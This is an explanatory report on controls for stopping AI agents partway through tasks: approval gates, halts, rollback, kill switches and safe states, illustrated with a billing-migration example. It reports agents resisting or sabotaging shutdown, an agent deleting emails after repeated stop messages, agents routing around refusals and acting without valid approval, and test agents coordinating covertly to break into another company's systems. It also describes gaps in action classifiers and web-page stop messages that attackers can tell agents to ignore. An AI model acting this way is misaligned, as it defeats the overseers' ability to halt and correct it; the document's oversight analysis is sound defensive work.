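# Stopping AI agents partway through a task: approval, halting, rollback and lessons from industrial shutdown systems

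## What stopping an agent partway through a task involves

An AI agent is an AI model together with the program that runs it and lets it use tools to act over many steps. An agent asked to file an expense claim, for example, reads the receipts, fills in the company's form, submits it, checks the result and continues, whereas a chatbot asked about the claim writes a reply. If the form rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. The example comes from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), which defines an agent as a model that works out the steps itself instead of following a fixed script.

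Each of those steps can change something real, such as a file, an account or a customer's bank balance, so people who run agents need ways to stop them partway through. This is harder than closing a program because other systems may still be processing requests the agent sent a second ago, and the agent may have finished half of something that makes sense only as a whole. Chemical plants and refineries have a similar problem with physical processes. Their operators rely on safety instrumented systems, which use sensors, logic and shutdown valves separate from the normal controls to bring the process to a safe condition when a measured value crosses a limit. Despite the resemblance, it isn't obvious how much of that practice carries over to software.

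### The agent loop

A fictional company uses an agent to move 1,000 customers from an old billing system to a new one. For each customer, the agent reads the old record, creates a new one, charges the balance due, deletes the old record and sends the customer an email. That makes five actions per customer and 5,000 in total.

The charge shows how an agent carries out a single action. The model receives a prompt containing its instructions, a list of available tools and a record of the task so far. It returns a request in a fixed format, with the name of the charging tool, a customer number and an amount. The agent program, the ordinary software around the model (often called the harness), reads the request and contacts the payment company, using stored credentials (passwords or digital keys) to access the account. The payment company takes the money and sends back a receipt or an error message.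 The agent program adds this result to the prompt and queries the model again, which can now request the deletion.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where one user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of requesting another tool call.

An AI model produces requests for actions, and a separate program carries them out. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, applies this to stopping an agent. When a model is asked to send an email, it produces a request, and no email leaves until the program that holds the mail account acts on it. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown likewise has no effect until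 a program executes it. People can therefore halt an agent by conventional means, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model goes on to produce.

Perez is right in principle, but it can be hard to tell which program has to stop.

Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, run on the model provider's own servers. The servers usually return the result to the model before the customer's program sees it, so that program has no chance to hold back the request or the result. Credentials may also be kept elsewhere. In the hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the keys to many outside services stay in a vault. A go-between program fetches them and makes the call, so the agent program never holds them. Stopping the agent program therefore doesn't withdraw the keys. Withdrawing them prevents the model from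 reaching those services but leaves it running.

One tool call can also start a long series of actions. If the model requests a script that charges forty customers and the program runs it, the script makes all forty charges without any further request from the model. Sometimes the system an agent is acting on stops it. Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion. According to Perez, the company did not know at the time where the intrusion came from.

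### The halt at customer 413

Suppose an operator halts the billing agent at customer 413, after the charge and before the deletion. The agent has completed 2,063 of its 5,000 actions, and the customers are in the following states.

| Customers | Old record | New record | Balance charged | Email sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 412 | Deleted | Exists | Yes | Yes |
| 413 | Exists | Exists | Yes | No |
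| 414 to 1,000 | Exists | None | No | No |

The agent has finished 412 customers and has not started on 587, but it stopped partway through customer 413. That customer now has live accounts in both the old and new billing systems, the old one still shows a balance they have paid, and nobody has told them anything. If the old system runs its usual billing that night, it may charge them again. Restarting the agent at customer 413 could also charge them again, because it would first read the old record, which shows the balance as unpaid.

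If the stop had come while the model was still generating its request for the charge, the program could have thrown the request away and no money would have moved. If it had come while the payment company was processing the charge, the operator might not have known whether the money had moved. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop controls in agent software, treats everything before the commit point as preparation. After that point, a tool cannot take its action back by itself. The commit point for an email is the handover for delivery, and for a charge it is the request that captures the payment.

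### Approval, halt and repair

An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person or a rule allows it. It sits between the model's request and the program's execution of it, so a refused charge never reaches the payment company. Users of Anthropic's apps can set an action to always run, wait for approval or never run, and the company's coding agent can also present a whole plan for approval before it starts work. In the billing task, a gate on everything except reading would require 4,000 decisions. Approving the plan would require only one, but the approver would see five sensible steps and not the amount on any customer's bill.

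An approval gate does not stop an error that the reviewer fails to recognise, and a refusal can leave the task half done. If a reviewer approves the charge for customer 413 and then refuses the deletion, the result is the same as it was after the halt.

A halt stops the agent after its task has begun. If it works, it prevents all later actions, including those not covered by any gate, so the operator does not need to foresee which action would be bad. It cannot undo actions that have already passed the commit point. It can also fail to stop work still under way, because in two common protocols for connecting agents with tools and with each other, a cancellation is only a request, and it may not succeed, according to *Airlock* (2026).

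Repair deals with what has already happened. It may mean restoring a checkpoint (a saved earlier state) or running a compensating action, which offsets an action that can't be erased, as a refund offsets a charge. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that a program can always cut the agent's own context back to an earlier point but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. A delivered email, for example, can't be recalled, however well the model plans.

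Suppose the agent had misread the balances from the start and overcharged every customer it billed. An approval gate on the first charge could have prevented this, provided the reviewer compared the amount with the old record. Halting the agent prevents overcharges for the remaining 587 customers, but the 413 who have already paid need refunds, and refunding the excess will not cover any overdraft fees their banks charged in the meantime.

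Operators tend to expect more of these controls than the software delivers. Khan spells out what the names of the controls and their documentation lead people to assume:

- While the agent waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes place.
- A rejected action never takes place.
- When the agent resumes, no action happens a second time.
- Once the operator sees a cancellation or a timeout, nothing further from that run takes effect.

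Khan tested six widely used frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and none fully met these expectations. The list does not include rollback, which returns the agent and the systems it changed to an earlier state, because rollback happens after the stop. An operator who expects "cancel" to reverse 413 charges needs rollback.

### Pauses, permanent stops and redirection

For a paused task to continue from where it stopped, the system has to save the agent's place. Anthropic's hosted service does this with a log kept outside the agent program. If the program crashes, a fresh copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. But the log records only the agent's run, not changes made elsewhere during the pause. If customer 413 phones during the pause and persuades a clerk to delete the old record by hand, the agent will resume by requesting the deletion of a record that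 no longer exists.

After a permanent stop, the agent does not return to the task. People have to decide whether to finish moving customer 413 or undo the move, and they or another program have to carry out the decision.

Redirection changes the agent's instructions and lets it carry on. The operator might tell the billing agent to leave business customers in the old system. Redirection relies on the model more than other interventions do, because the model has to identify which of its earlier steps no longer fit. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents built on six models, using tasks in which users added to, revised or withdrew their instructions midway. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions that the new instructions had made outdated. Redirection is therefore a poor choice in an emergency, because it works only if the model interprets the new instruction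 correctly, whereas a halt can stop the program without involving the model.

### What a safe state is

A safe state is one in which a stopped system, and everything it was acting on, can be left alone without harm resulting. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that such requirements rarely specify what counts as one.

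Some machines are easy to stop. An escalator, for example, can still be used as a staircase when its power is cut. A chemical plant is harder to stop because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. An abrupt halt can release them, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order.

The billing task is closer to the chemical plant. Cutting the power to the agent program doesn't harm the program, but the two billing systems are still running, and the hazard is in what they will do next with customer 413. Just after the agent emailed customer 412, the company could have left everything alone for a week, because every customer had one record in one system or the other. Three actions later that was no longer true. Two more actions would have made it true again, but the company would have had to let an agent that somebody had reason to stop delete one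 more record and send one more email.

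## Approval before an action runs

The main argument for approval gates is that an action stopped before it runs doesn't have to be undone. But the reviewer has to understand the request and answer it in time, and people who answer hundreds of requests approve most of them.

### From request to answer

Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* documents a ready-made approval check for agent developers. When the model requests a tool, the check looks for it on a list of tools that may run without approval. If the tool isn't listed and the user hasn't already chosen to trust it for the session, the agent pauses and shows the user the tool's name and exact input. The call runs only if the user answers yes. For example, if a developer lists file reading but not file deletion, the agent can read a settings file without asking, but it asks before deleting old logs.

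Approval may take seconds if the user is at the keyboard, or days if the request goes to a manager by email, so the agent program has to save the run and resume it later. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon Web Services' customer guidance, describes doing this with a token that identifies the waiting step. The workflow issues the token and pauses. A separate application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with a yes or no, and the run continues from that step.

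A reviewer deciding whether to approve the charge to customer 413 needs to see the balance on the old record as well as the tool's name and the amount. AWS advises developers to store the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences where the reviewer can open them. Many approval prompts include far less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that an uninformative prompt contributed to the harm in 31 of them. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

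The approval then has to apply only to that request. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had disclosed and fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product went on to do. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts behind it changed, for example when a script was rewritten. Santos-Grueiro proposes tying each approval to one operation, one target and a digital fingerprint of the contents. Where a separate service issues the approval, it also expires after a single use. An approval to charge customer 413 $86 could not then be used to charge customer 414, to charge $860 or to charge customer 413 twice. Some products also let the reviewer correct a request instead of only accepting or refusing it. LangChain, another kit for building agents, has this option, according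 to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the manual page for approvals in its coding agent Claude Code, has a similar rule for permission that users give in conversation. If the automatic reviewer has blocked the agent from overwriting a shared branch of code, telling the agent "you can force-push" does not lift the block. The user has to name the branch, and the permission covers one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones.

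A refusal is much weaker than a halt because it usually goes back to the model as the result of its request, and the agent carries on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another way to finish the job after a refusal, which may be safer or may be the same action in a different form. Claude Code counts refusals for this reason. After three in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops using its automatic reviewer and prompts the user again. In an unattended run there is usually no user to prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

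### When nobody answers

AWS recommends a time limit on every approval request. When the limit expires, the request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. Anthropic's Claude Code also denies an action if its automatic reviewer returns no verdict. By default, its unattended runs start in a mode that denies any call needing approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval.

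Blocking an action when its approval request expires is a sensible default if the action stands alone. In the middle of a task, however, a request that is expired or refused can leave a customer in both billing systems. The company could avoid this by asking for approval of all four changes for a customer together, before the agent makes the first one.

### Changes after the yes

Facts can also change while an approved action waits to run. A customer might pay by phone while the request to charge them sits in a queue. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain and OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, run approved calls without checking whether the approval still stands or whether anything outside has changed.

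Santos-Grueiro tested agents built on five models on tasks in which somebody withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, while the agent was working. The agents' instructions stated the rule about approvals. Agents that were notified of the change in time mostly respected it, and those built on three of the models almost always did. Without a notice, agents built on all five models mostly finished the task without valid approval, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

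The system that carries out an action needs to check again just before it writes the change, and the choice of check matters. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several checks on a database, using 16 kinds of operation such as restarting a job or deleting a file. A second program altered the data just before the agent's change went in. Some of these alterations made the agent's action unsafe, and others were harmless.

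When the system checked shortly before writing but not at the moment of writing, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe change, the same rate as with no check. That figure reflects how often the researchers inserted a harmful alteration between the check and the write, not how often one occurs in practice. Refusing to write whenever the record's version number had changed stopped every unsafe change, but it also blocked the action after 80% of the harmless alterations. Testing the conditions that had originally made the action safe blocked none of the harmless cases and stopped every unsafe change covered by a written condition, but it missed all five hazards that the written conditions left out.

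The conditions for the billing agent's charge might be that the old record exists and the balance is unpaid. The charge would then go ahead if a clerk corrected the customer's phone number during the wait, but not if the customer paid the balance.

### Which actions need an answer

Products offer several ways to avoid the 4,000 separate decisions of the billing task.

When Claude Code presents a plan, the user can approve it and let automatic checks handle the rest, approve it but review each edit by hand, or send it back. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that people read the plans. It doesn't mean that plans are more dangerous, since many of those users probably just want the plan changed. Reviewing a plan can also catch the mistake that bothers developers most, a misunderstanding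 of the task, before any work starts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they step in when an agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

Another approach is to sort actions by risk and by how easily someone could reverse them. In AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones run with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. How many approvals this avoids depends on the task. The billing company might let the agent create records freely and require only a notice for emails, but someone would still have to approve 1,000 charges and 1,000 deletions. Most agent work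 involves fewer irreversible actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and rated only 0.8% of them irreversible.

OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network, and asks for approval before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that of a typical 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval.

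Codex users can send those 720 requests to a second agent instead of a person. In this sample, the second agent refused seven. The main agent then found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in the other three. Trębacz and colleagues separate the two roles because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for most interactive sessions during 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decides. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit inside the project without review. For other actions, a classifier (a second language model) receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use explanations to persuade the classifier, and hostile text on a web page can't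 reach the classifier directly. A fast first pass deliberately blocks too much, and a slower second pass reconsiders what was blocked.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It let through about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite shared history.

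AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision on risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because planted text could make a dangerous request look harmless. It recommends that fixed rules decide, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. Withholding tool results from the classifier partly addresses this problem. However, fixed rules can detect a deletion but can't easily determine whether the user asked for it.

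### How people answer

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed steady.

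The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session.

People did better in an easier test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

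Some participants answered only the requests that a model referred to them. The model referred all seven oversteps, but these participants approved 46% of them. Others wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the oversteps, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then mostly said yes when asked. The oversteps in Yan's study were milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Still, a better filter evidently does little good if the reviewer approves the requests it refers.

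Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of harmed files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Industrial plant operators also sometimes disable protections that interrupt production too often.

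As people gain experience with an agent, they manually approve fewer of its actions and interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, done when manual approval was still Claude Code's default, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

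Anthropic infers that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That may be true, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, which shows attention to the work but not necessarily to its dangers. Watching also gets harder as runs get longer. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default.

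Knowing the risks does not seem to help either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not be accurate, but they give no sign that developers who are worried about the risks check more.

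### One harmful request in 500

Suppose the billing company has one reviewer, who answers 200 requests a day from its agents, and one request in 500 is harmful. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful requests, about the rate at which Yan's participants blocked oversteps when every action needed their approval. The reviewer then sees 0.4 harmful requests a day and misses 0.16 of them, or about one every six days.

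The result depends heavily on the catch rate. Here is the same workload with rates from the tests above.

| Share caught | Where the rate comes from | One slips through every |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 2.6 days |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | 2.9 days |
| 60% | The example | 6.3 days |
| 83% | Auto mode on 52 real oversteps | 15 days |
| 89% | Auto mode on the testers' dangerous commands | 23 days |

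A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 499 times out of 500, so they have almost no reason to stay alert. False alarms are the other problem. If auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless requests and caught 83% of harmful ones, it would stop about 0.8 harmless requests and 0.33 harmful ones a day, so seven in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. That is tolerable if the agent can try another route, but it would be maddening if every refusal ended the run.

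Even the gate that misses one harmful request a week is worth having, because it still stops 0.24 a day, about one every four days, and leaves the company nothing to repair. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked one of its own agents from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after the agent failed to upload it to an internal drive. Auto mode also blocked an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. People could have restarted the training jobs at some expense, but no halt or rollback could reliably have made the report private again. Anthropic nevertheless warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

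### Harm that one request does not reveal

Most approval gates check each request separately. Suppose the billing company lets its agents refund up to $50 without approval. An agent that misread its instructions could refund $49 to each of 400 customers without approval, and the company would lose $19,600.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) argues that individually plausible actions can add up to an unsafe result, so a safeguard has to take earlier steps into account. Auto mode's classifier receives the earlier tool calls and might catch the refunds, but only if they reach it. When Claude writes a program that calls several tools, the classifier reviews the program once and not the calls inside it. Codex's reviewer receives nothing that happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could pursue them there, or could word a request to look harmless.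 Detecting gradual drift over a long run requires monitoring the whole run.

The safety of other commands depends on something outside the command. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, describe an operator who types "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat interface for a factory machine. A light curtain, a set of sensor beams, guards the machine. The command is safe while the beams are clear but dangerous when somebody's arm is blocking them.

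A reviewer who sees only the text of the command cannot tell these two cases apart. If they always give the same answer, they are right in one case and wrong in the other. Guessing does no better on average. A reviewer who says yes with probability *q* is right with probability *q* when the beams are clear and 1 − *q* when they are blocked, so the expected number of correct answers across the two cases is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1, whatever *q* is.

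Taukoor and colleagues tested four small language models on 15 such pairs, counting a pair only if the model got both cases right. No model could reliably tell the cases apart when given only the command, or the command and the machine's safety rules. When the researchers added the state of the equipment, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. A stronger model might well get all 15 right with that information, but no model can without it, and neither can a person whose approval prompt shows only the command.

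Sensor readings also go out of date. Someone can reach through the light curtain a second after the reviewer approves a speed change, so the machine's controller has to check the beams again before it changes the speed.

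## Halting an agent that is already running

Someone who sees a billing agent overcharging customers can type "stop" into its chat window, but this works only if the model receives the message and acts on it. They can also use other software to cut the agent off, for example by killing its program or revoking its keys. This doesn't depend on the model, but an agent's parts often run on several machines belonging to different companies, and stopping one part can leave the others running.

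### Typing "stop"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people can run on their own computers and instruct by text message. According to Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the record of the task to fit the model's prompt. The shortened record no longer contained the instruction to wait.

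The agent started deleting emails. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The screenshots that Willison describes show the agent still issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her later telling the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on that machine. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

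Compaction explains why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it carried on after Yue's later messages telling it to stop. A typed message has no effect until the agent program adds it to the prompt, and some programs hold new messages until the model finishes its current run of tool calls. The model may also have received the messages and requested more deletions anyway. The published exchange fits either explanation. Killing the processes worked in any case, because it removed the program that was carrying out the deletions.

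Firmer instructions might not have helped. Perez cites Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97% of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over the user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. Perez cautions that such contrived tests show that resistance is possible, not that it is common.

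Agents can also obey too readily. In another case that Perez recounts, a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's, then told an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights, and the agent did so. A model cannot reliably verify who sent a stop command, so separate software has to do that.

### Stop messages for somebody else's agent

A company under attack from an outsider's agent can't kill the agent's processes, but it controls the web pages the agent reads and could put a stop message there. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduced a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to test whether agents stop when they read such a message.

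The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal details from a site or scanning it for security flaws, worded to get past the models' usual refusals. They placed a stop message in the second page that each agent opened, and they tried four kinds of message:

- A direct command to stop, written by hand.
- A legal notice citing laws against computer misuse.
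- A string of text that an algorithm had optimised to make one small model refuse.
- AutoGuard, a hidden passage found by an automated search for wording that would lead a model to conclude that its task was illegitimate.

The main score is the share of agents that stopped as soon as they encountered the message, excluding those that had already refused the task. If 20 out of 100 agents refuse at the outset and 40 stop at the message, the score is 40 ÷ 80, or 50%. Lee and colleagues also showed the same messages to agents doing 250 legitimate tasks, using only GPT-5.2.

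| Stop message | Malicious agents that stopped at the message | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results for malicious agents varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard stopped 98% of agents that used the model Grok-4.3 and could read images. Agents using Gemma4 stopped 8.9% of the time on average across all four messages. When the agent's own instructions told it to ignore stop messages in web pages, AutoGuard's average stop rate fell to 16.4% and the direct command's to 7.7%. Any attacker who has heard of the method can add such an instruction. Lee and colleagues also tested an "uncensored" model, altered to remove its refusals. It still stopped for AutoGuard 39% of the time, but for the legal notice only 0.16%.

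Results outside the laboratory would probably be worse. Lee and colleagues tested only compliance (whether the model stops after receiving the message), not delivery (whether the message reaches the model). If half the attacking agents never opened the page with the message, AutoGuard's 47% would drop to about 24%. They ran each combination once and recorded whether agents stopped, not whether the harm took place.

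The effect on legitimate agents is a more serious obstacle. A direct command tells every agent that reads it to stop, whatever its task, so a shop that put one on its pages would turn away nearly all its customers' agents. AutoGuard does somewhat better because its wording makes the model judge the task, but on GPT-5.2 it halted about 50% of malicious runs and cut the completion of legitimate tasks by 57 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting stop messages to sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would spare agents that are only browsing, but customers' agents also need to use the payment page.

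### Six places to cut an agent off

People who run an agent themselves can stop it without instructing the model to stop. Perez identifies six places where someone can do this and argues that halting the agent at any one of them stops it only partially.

| Site | What the halt cuts | Who usually controls it | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Model provider | Actions the model has already requested |
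| Interfaces to tools | Access to a tool or service | Company using the agent | The agent program, which may retry or find another route |
| The agent program's server | The program | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Answers from the model | Model provider | The agent program and its unfinished tool calls |
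| The processors | Access to the chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already installed, since export controls cover only their purchase |
| The power supply | Electricity to the machines | Utility or data centre | Machines elsewhere, and work already handed to them |

Suppose the billing agent has just sent the charge for customer 413. Stopping the model's output then prevents it from asking to delete the old record, but the charge still goes through. If a script that charges forty customers is already running, it will charge the remaining ones too.

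Tool interfaces are closer to the harm. The billing company can block the charging tool and let the agent keep reading records, which may help staff work out what went wrong. But the model may try another route, such as the payment company's website, just as it may after a refused request. Blocking the agent's account at the payment company closes all these routes at once, unless the agent can use another account.

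Yue halted the agent at its server. This worked because the whole program ran on one computer that she could reach. A company that rents servers would do the same through its cloud provider's control panel.

Halting an agent at the model's servers can affect far more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't finish restoring access until 1 July, according to Perez. A provider can also block a single customer's account, but the billing company has to rely on the provider to do it.

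Some researchers propose chips that would shut down unless their permission to run was regularly renewed, but nobody can yet stop a single misbehaving agent through the processors it runs on.

Cutting the power to an agent works on a small scale. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says of a local cutoff, "You literally unplug a cable," but he considers the same thing almost impossible on a global scale. Even locally, somebody has to know which machines to unplug, and the billing company may not know where its cloud provider runs the agent. A sudden power cut can also corrupt the logs that staff would need to check whether the agent had charged customer 413.

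### A commercial kill switch

On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike released an "AI Kill Switch" as part of its product Falcon Guardian. The switch works through a gateway, a program that passes an agent's requests to its model. When a company's security staff use the switch, the gateway stops passing on the agent's requests. This lets the company cut off its own agent's access to the model without involving the model's provider or affecting the provider's other customers.

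The switch doesn't yet cover much else. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), CrowdStrike is still developing controls for the agent's machines, cloud services, user identities, online applications and browsers. It plans to add a way to terminate agents on those machines but has given no date. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the switch as a foundation for coordinated containment.

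Subin's *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (2026) reports that the switch leaves the agent's code in place and that a person has to decide both to cut the agent off and to reconnect it. A CrowdStrike executive quoted in the article calls the process "very binary" and says that customers either kill the agent or don't. Cutting off model access may stop an agent only partly, though. If the company did this to the billing agent, the model would request no more charges, but the forty-customer script would run to the end. An agent with a second connection to a model, outside the gateway, could keep working.

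### Sub-agents, queued jobs and restarts

Agents can start other agents to share the work. If the billing company had used ten sub-agents, each handling 100 customers, killing the program that started them might leave all ten running on other servers. They could go on charging customers while the main agent's window showed that it had stopped.

Sub-agents may also find ways to coordinate that their operators never planned. Investigators found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages through a shared store of software components during the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Of these agents, 700 joined the attack. Perez treats that channel as another place to apply a halt, beyond the original six. Cutting it would have stopped the agents from coordinating but not from acting separately.

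Limits set before a task begins make sub-agents easier to find later. Anthropic's hosted agent service caps how many agents can run at once in a session and how many levels of delegation are allowed, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). If the cap is ten agents and the operator has found eight, up to two more may still be running.

Queued jobs can still run after every agent has stopped. The billing agent might have scheduled customers' emails in the mail service for nine the next morning, or set a script to retry failed charges overnight. Neither job needs the agent again, so the operator has to cancel each one in the system that holds it.

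Restarts are a more awkward problem because the software that causes them is working as intended. Many servers run a supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they stop unexpectedly. A supervisor may be unable to distinguish a program that crashed from one that an operator killed. Similarly, Anthropic's hosted service resumes crashed agents from a saved log, so it could bring back an agent that somebody had just killed unless the operator also ended the session.

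### Measures short of termination

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by Bengio and colleagues with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists interruptibility as one of its ten principles for managing agents. People should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. The report says developers should provide a range of measures, from slowing the agent down to terminating it, and companies that deploy the agent should match their response to the severity of the problem. It cites IBM's "containment ladder", which starts with limits on how often an agent can call its tools and ends with a kill switch that allows no recovery.

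The mildest measure for the billing agent would be to slow it down. A limit of one charge a minute would give staff time to compare the next few amounts with the old records. A pause goes further. The agent program stops sending requests to the model and running tools but keeps its place in the task, so the pause is easy to reverse. However, pausing depends on the agent program, so it may fail if the fault is there, and it doesn't recall work already handed to other systems.

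If the company removes write access, the agent can still read the billing records but can't change them. Staff can then ask it what it did, though they should check its answers against the records. The company also has to revoke the agent's payment key, since a read-only database account doesn't prevent charges.

Revoking the agent's credentials stops it, and any copy or sub-agent that uses the same credentials, from using a service at all. The service itself has to reject the credential, because a script may hold another copy even after the agent program's own copy is deleted. Some services check only a token's expiry date, not whether its issuer has revoked it, so a revoked token can keep working until it expires. Revoking a shared credential also stops other software that depends on it, such as a nightly billing run that uses the same payment key. Giving each agent its own credentials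 avoids this.

Isolating the agent's server cuts its network connections but leaves it switched on, so the agent can't reach the billing systems and investigators can still examine the server's memory. Terminating the agent's program erases whatever it held only in memory, which may include the record of its last few actions. The company can isolate the server first, copy that record, and then terminate the program.

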